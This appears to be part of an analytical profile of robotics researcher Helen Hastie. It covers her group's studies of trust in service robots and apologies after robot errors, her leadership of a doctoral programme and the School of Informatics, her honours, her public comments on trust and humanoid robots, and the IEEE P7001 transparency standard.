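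General attitudes to robots hardly changed, with an average negativity score of 2.39 at the start and 2.40 at the end on a five-point scale. Of the 21 people, 18 described the robot as a tool, and 15 said they would go on using it. These figures are probably biased in the robot's favour, because people who had lost interest were less likely to complete the final survey, and about a quarter of those who completed it mentioned the free coffee. In a separate analysis of 112 visits, the strongest predictor of satisfaction was whether the robot had served the right drink. Together, the seven factors in that analysis, including age, gender and the length of the conversation, explained only about a third of the variation in satisfaction.

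The results were worse outside a university. In *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026) describe installing an improved version of the robot for five weeks in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, in the north of England. The residents named it Basil, after the hotel manager in *Fawlty Towers*. The researchers wanted to know whether people would keep coming back to a robot that presented information as a story. An earlier experiment with a direction-giving robot, by Wilson, Lim, Hastie and Aylett (2025), had suggested that stories might make a robot seem more adaptable.

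Basil served 44 coffees to 32 people, too few to answer the question. The paper reports that 23 of them used the robot only once, though its other figures imply 24. One person had four coffees. Lost and shared loyalty cards also made these numbers unreliable.

The interviews, with five residents and two members of staff, are more informative. At lunchtime people could hardly hear Basil, and it had trouble picking up their speech. The text on the tablet was too small, the coffee was lukewarm at first, and the machine broke down in the second week. One resident took the cup away too early and got no coffee. The machine could make macchiatos, but one member of staff said most residents knew "two types of coffee: black and white". The robot was supposed to give staff more time to talk to residents. In a way it did, but they spent that time helping people use the robot.

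Novelty explains some of the difference between the two field studies. A member of staff called Basil a "shiny new toy in the corner", and most residents had satisfied their curiosity after one coffee. The common room's users worked or studied in a computing department, and some learned where to stand and how to speak to be understood. Residents who could get a coffee faster from the bistro staff had little reason to make that effort. But the places, users and machines all differed, so the studies can't show which difference mattered most.

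### Apologies and broken promises

Hastie's group has also studied what a robot should say after it makes a mistake. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study in which a robot repeatedly gave verbal and non-verbal information that didn't match, as if it had said "left" while pointing right. The researchers compared a general apology with apologies that added something, such as a warning or a promise. The repeated mismatches reduced trust overall, and trust fell significantly further when the robot broke a promise than when it gave a general apology.

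The result makes sense because a promise gives people a definite expectation, so the next failure is both a mistake and a broken promise. A robot that kept its promise might still benefit from having made it, so the result doesn't show that promises are always harmful. It does suggest that designers should have a robot promise to improve only if it can correct the fault.

*Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes an independent University of Michigan study from the same year with broadly similar results. After three mistakes, none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored people's trust. Together, the two studies suggest that wording can limit the damage from a failure but is a poor substitute for fixing the fault.

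Findings about trust in robots depend on how researchers measure it, and most studies in this field use questionnaires. Some of the questions don't suit the experiment. In the barista videos, for example, participants had to rate whether using the robot would have "dangerous and harmful consequences", and the two versions scored about the same. *Building and breaking trust* (Nesset, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Hastie co-supervised, therefore compares different trust scales before turning to repeated failures. It also tests the same kind of mismatch between words and actions with both a human actor and a robot.

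In 2024 Hastie and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction. Vulnerability matters because trusting someone usually means accepting that you could be worse off if they let you down. People who rate a robot after watching it on video risk nothing if they are wrong, while an operator who trusts an underwater vehicle too much could lose it.

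## Leadership, honours and public views: institutional records and her own statements

### A PhD programme across two universities

While her group was running its experiments on trust, Hastie was also helping to direct the Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems (CDT-RAS), for which Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh each have their own director. At centres of this kind, a British research council funds yearly cohorts of PhD students, who take courses and do projects together as well as their own research. The CDT-RAS degree takes four years.

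The first programme began in 2014 and recruited five cohorts. The University of Edinburgh's *£18m funding boost for Robotics research in Scotland* (2024) reports that its renewal was worth £18 million, with Hastie and Michael Mistry as the new directors. Although the page is dated 2024, the renewed programme runs from 2019 to 2027. The plan was to train 90 students in five cohorts over eight years, with research on safety and on safe interaction between robots, people and their surroundings. This allows for five annual intakes, the last in 2023, and four years for the final cohort to finish.

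The best record of the programme under Hastie and Mistry is the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Annual Review 2021/2022* (2022), for which Hastie wrote the foreword. The two directors chaired the executive, which recruited students, chose supervisors, managed the budgets and looked after students' welfare. They also chaired a yearly meeting of all active supervisors to check the quality of the courses and research. A steering group chaired by an industry representative had the final say. It reviewed strategy, settled disputes the executive could not, and monitored licensing and the ownership of inventions.

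Second-year students spent a semester on group projects. In 2022 they built two soft robots for a competition and a dialogue system for Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge, a subject close to Hastie's earlier research. Other students took internships with Amazon, Google and SeeByte, which made the software used in her underwater vehicle studies. A small fund supported prototypes that might become commercial products. Companies seem to have taken an interest in the students' work. According to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Student news*, 34 industry partners attended the online annual conference in October 2021, along with 70 students and 30 academics.

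By 30 September 2022 the two programmes together had 75 current students and 35 alumni. The plan for 90 students implied an average intake of 18 a year, and 15 joined in September 2021. In her foreword, Hastie describes a difficult period in which the pandemic had kept teaching and conferences online, so a slightly small intake is unsurprising. The review is a document for funders and sponsors, and it covers prizes much more fully than students who struggled or left.

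### The Minerva award

In 2021 the CDT-RAS won the Minerva Informatics Equality Award, a European prize for university departments and laboratories that support women in computing. Google sponsored the prize, which was worth €5,000. Hastie said at the time that women and non-binary students made up 33% of the 2020 cohort, and that none had left from either the 2019 or 2020 cohort.

The programme required unconscious bias training for academics involved in recruitment and put a female academic on the interview panel for every female applicant. Female academics visited other universities to encourage applications. In February 2021 the programme started a mentoring scheme, after a student group, Women in Robotics Edinburgh, asked for more guidance.

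The figures are good for robotics, but they cover very few people. A third of a cohort of 15 is five students, and one or two different decisions would change the percentage noticeably. The 2020 students had been there for only about a year when the programme won the award, so their perfect retention was an early result. The mentoring scheme began after they arrived, so it can't explain the make-up of their cohort. Hastie said the numbers had been rising since 2017, which was before the renewal that made her a director. Barbara Webb, an Edinburgh professor of biorobotics, was mainly responsible for equality and diversity on the programme.

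### The National Robotarium

The National Robotarium is on the Heriot-Watt campus. The regional funding committee approved its business case in December 2018. The UK Government contributed £21 million, and the building opened in September 2022. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics puts the Robotarium's total value at £26 million.

Hastie was one of its academic leads. Data-Driven Innovation, the regional investment programme that helped to fund the building, published an undated profile of her, *Professor Helen Hastie*. In it, she said that she brought experience of both industry and universities to the post and that the goal was a strong link between the two. She also wanted the doctoral students to lead the "safe deployment" of robots in the real world.

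The new building gave her field more space, with laboratories for human-robot interaction and a "living lab" for testing technology in a home-like setting. The centre had its own chief executive, Stewart Miller, a chief operating officer, and engineering and business development staff, so Hastie probably guided the research and represented the universities rather than managing daily operations. She left for Edinburgh 11 months after the building opened, so the centre's later results are limited evidence of her leadership.

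### Honours

In March 2022 the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, elected Hastie a Fellow (FRSE). She was one of 80 new Fellows, who joined about 1,700 existing Fellows. The Edinburgh Reporter included her in its list of notable names from the city, along with her CDT-RAS colleague Webb and the singer Annie Lennox, an Honorary Fellow.

Hastie was a founding member of the society's Young Academy. The Young Academy of Scotland's *YAS members and alumni welcomed into the RSE* names her as one of seven former members elected as Fellows that year. It explains that members don't become Fellows automatically, and that the society assesses candidates' achievements, professional standing and contribution to wider society. The fellowship is the most selective of her honours, but it covers all the arts and sciences, business and public life, so it is not a specific judgement on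 her robotics research.

In the same year Women in Robotics, an international network, named her one of its top 50 women in the field.

### Head of the School of Informatics

Hastie became Head of School on 7 August 2023, the third woman in the post, after Johanna Moore and Jane Hillston. Edinburgh was celebrating 60 years of computer science and artificial intelligence that year. In her statement on the appointment, she said she looked forward to supporting the School's research and teaching and "enhancing its global impact".

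Published staff numbers for the School differ. According to the announcement of her appointment, it had more than 500 academic and research staff and more than 2,000 students. An undated page on the School's website lists the same number of students but only "over 280" academic and research staff, and describes the School as the largest in the UK. The two staff figures probably cover different groups of people, since there would surely be other evidence of a loss of more than 200 staff.

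The clearest document from her headship is a strategic plan that the University of Edinburgh (2024) completed for the School in August 2024. Its four priorities are people, research, learning and teaching, and civic and social responsibility. These come from the university's strategy for 2030, so they are weak evidence of Hastie's personal preferences. Under "people", the School committed to recruiting and keeping good staff and to making staff and students feel that they belong. The plan also lists curiosity, integrity and humility among the School's values, and describes curiosity as welcoming evidence that challenges one's views.

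The School announced on 18 April 2024 that it had won an Athena Swan Silver Award, according to a University of Edinburgh news list. Athena Swan is a British scheme that assesses universities and departments on gender equality. The award fits Hastie's record at the CDT-RAS, but it came only eight months after she started. Departments have to show progress over several years to win at that level, so much of the credit must go to work done while Hillston was head.

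Hastie also had more ceremonial duties. A photograph published by the Edinburgh Futures Institute shows her taking visitors from the British Standards Institution around a robotics laboratory when the BSI began funding scholarships in AI and data ethics. In *SUPPORTING Access to education*, Hastie, a graduate of the university and a donor to it, told other alumni that helping students to study there was "very close to my heart".

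The University of Edinburgh's *Latest news* for 2026 lists several developments at the School since then, including a £6.2 million award for protecting energy systems against quantum attacks, a student and alumni company that raised $5.3 million, and the arrival of the AI researcher Jonathan May on a Turing AI Global Fellowship. These are the achievements of the researchers and founders. A head of school can make such work easier through appointments, budgets and space, but the public record doesn't show which of these successes depended on Hastie's decisions.

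### Her views on trust

Hastie explained her research to general readers in *Teaching robots and humans to trust each other*, which *The Scotsman* published on 5 July 2022. She began with dogs, which seem able to read their owners, and asked whether robots could learn to do the same. A robot would have to work out what a person needs, intends and feels from their words, their body language and the way they speak, or prosody, which was the subject of her PhD.

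Her main example was an experiment in which a robot helps someone through a maze and accidentally tells them to turn the wrong way. The robot then has to judge whether the person has stopped trusting it and decide how to regain their trust. Hastie wrote that the robot would need a cognitive model, a working account of how people think and react, to interpret the person's behaviour. Heriot-Watt was working on the problem with Imperial College London and the University of Manchester as part of the Node in Trust.

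She wanted people to have an "appropriate" amount of trust in robots, and she had used similar language before. According to the notice for her inaugural lecture at Heriot-Watt University, she would use her work on underwater vehicles to present techniques for establishing "the appropriate level of trust" through dialogue and explanation. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do. If an underwater vehicle is reliable at following a pipeline but poor at identifying damage, its operator should leave it alone for the first task and check its work on the second.

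The *Scotsman* article is less balanced than this idea requires, because all its examples are about people trusting robots too little. Hastie wrote about repairing lost trust and reassuring operators that robots are competent, and said that the right level of trust would lead to greater acceptance and adoption. That is true only if the robots deserve more trust than they get. If people already rely on a robot too much, explaining its weaknesses should make them use it less. Hastie had only a short newspaper column, and her group's experiments consider trust after failures, but the article presents appropriate trust mainly as a way to get robots adopted.

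In the article, Hastie observed that workplace robots usually did repetitive jobs under human supervision, and that people hesitated to give them more complex roles. Her plans for care were similarly cautious. Researchers at the National Robotarium's assisted living laboratory would study how robots could "support and complement carers" and help people live independently for longer.

### Humanoid and general-purpose robots

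In October 2022, a few days after Tesla showed a prototype of its humanoid robot Optimus, Hastie commented on humanoid robots in BBC News' *Tesla's Optimus and the problem with humanoids*. She said that robots were a very long way from being able to multi-task, and that a robot's suitability for the task it was designed for mattered most. She also warned that a robot that looked too human would "put off the human". This effect is called the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite convincingly human.

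The usual argument for humanoid robots is that buildings and tools are made for human bodies, so a robot with arms and legs could work anywhere that people do. This argument is strong if one machine can do many different jobs. If it can do only a few, legs and balance make the robot harder to build for little benefit. Owen Nicholson, the head of the robot vision company Slamcore, said in the same article that wheeled robots and drones are much easier to control. Hastie's doubt about multi-tasking therefore supports her preference for robots built around a task, and a highly capable general-purpose robot would weaken the case for that preference. Her objection to an overly human appearance would remain, because it concerns people's reactions rather than the robot's abilities.

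Hastie's comment was about the robots of 2022 and shouldn't be read as a forecast for 2026 or later. It is consistent with the robots she has used in her own research, which range from underwater vehicles with no face to the Robo-Barista's talking head.

She returned to the subject on BBC Radio 4 on 21 April 2026, when the physicist Jim Al-Khalili interviewed her for *The Life Scientific*, a series about scientists' lives and work. The BBC's programme description, *Helen Hastie on the future of human-robot relations* (2026), describes her hope that robots will be trusted teammates that can hold a conversation and explain what they are doing. Its example of a robot people would like to interact with is Wall-E, the rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 animated film. Wall-E is a box on caterpillar tracks with large, expressive eyes. People find him easy to read although he looks nothing like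 a person, which fits what Hastie had said about humanoids in 2022.

The same description calls the early dialogue systems of her career "the ancestors of today's generative AI". Those systems did the same job as generative AI, but they were built so differently that the technical connection is loose.

### A standard for transparency

Hastie's most detailed public contribution to the rules for robots and AI is a technical standard on transparency that she helped to write. The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, publishes standards that companies can choose to follow and that regulators or customers can ask for. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the transparency standard. Hastie is one of the paper's 13 authors, who are listed almost alphabetically, so her position does not indicate her share of the work.

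The group wanted to turn transparency from a general principle into something an assessor could test. They defined it as giving people information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, and meaningful to them. Because different people need different information, the standard sets separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and the assessor checks whether the feature required at each level is present.

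The paper gives shortened versions of two of these scales, as they apply to robots.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation as the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and the robot's physical actions |
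| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but a designer can choose among those for users. One of the paper's worked examples is RoboTED, an imaginary talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes. An earlier risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared about them, and that parents might trust it too much. It also found that the bear kept no record of events, so nobody could properly investigate an accident. Adding a data recorder brings RoboTED to level 2 for investigators. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because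 its makers provide a manual about the risks and an interactive guide. It reaches level 1 for the public by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes up.

The second example uses the standard before a product exists. An imaginary company planning a vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides that the robot must log its high-level decisions but doesn't need to answer users' questions, because lights and sounds can indicate its few behaviours. The company has to write down why it rejected the higher levels. This is the most useful part of the method, because it makes designers think about transparency at the start, when a recorder or an explanation function is still fairly easy to add.

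The standard doesn't specify how to build any of these features. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot that comes with a suitable manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. They wanted companies to publish the level for every group and to use an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a product needs. The standard makes products easier to compare, but it can't by itself stop a company from choosing levels that are too low.

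Hastie's own research helps show how hard the higher levels are to reach. MIRIAM's answers about why an underwater vehicle acted as it did were reconstructions based on an expert's knowledge. They look like level 3 for users, but the definition of transparency requires information that is honest and relevant to the causes. Level 4 for accident investigators is stricter, since the log must contain the robot's reasons and recording them would require access to its control system. Language models have made it much easier to produce fluent answers to "why" and "what if" questions, but not to ensure that they are true.

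The paper also discusses excessive trust, which the *Scotsman* article left out. It cites evidence that explanations can make people too confident in a system, and warns about automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine must be right. It adds that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. A full explanation of RoboTED's behaviour, for instance, might reveal personal information about the child who owned it.

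The IEEE accepted the finished standard on 8 December 2021 and published it in 2022. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) again lists Hastie as an author. It covers robots and software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems, and focuses particularly on systems that could cause harm, including psychological, economic and societal harm. The working group deliberately left out machine consciousness and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but said a later version could cover them if necessary.

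A committee made that decision about the scope of a standard, so it is not evidence of what Hastie thinks about more advanced AI. She does not appear to have said publicly whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
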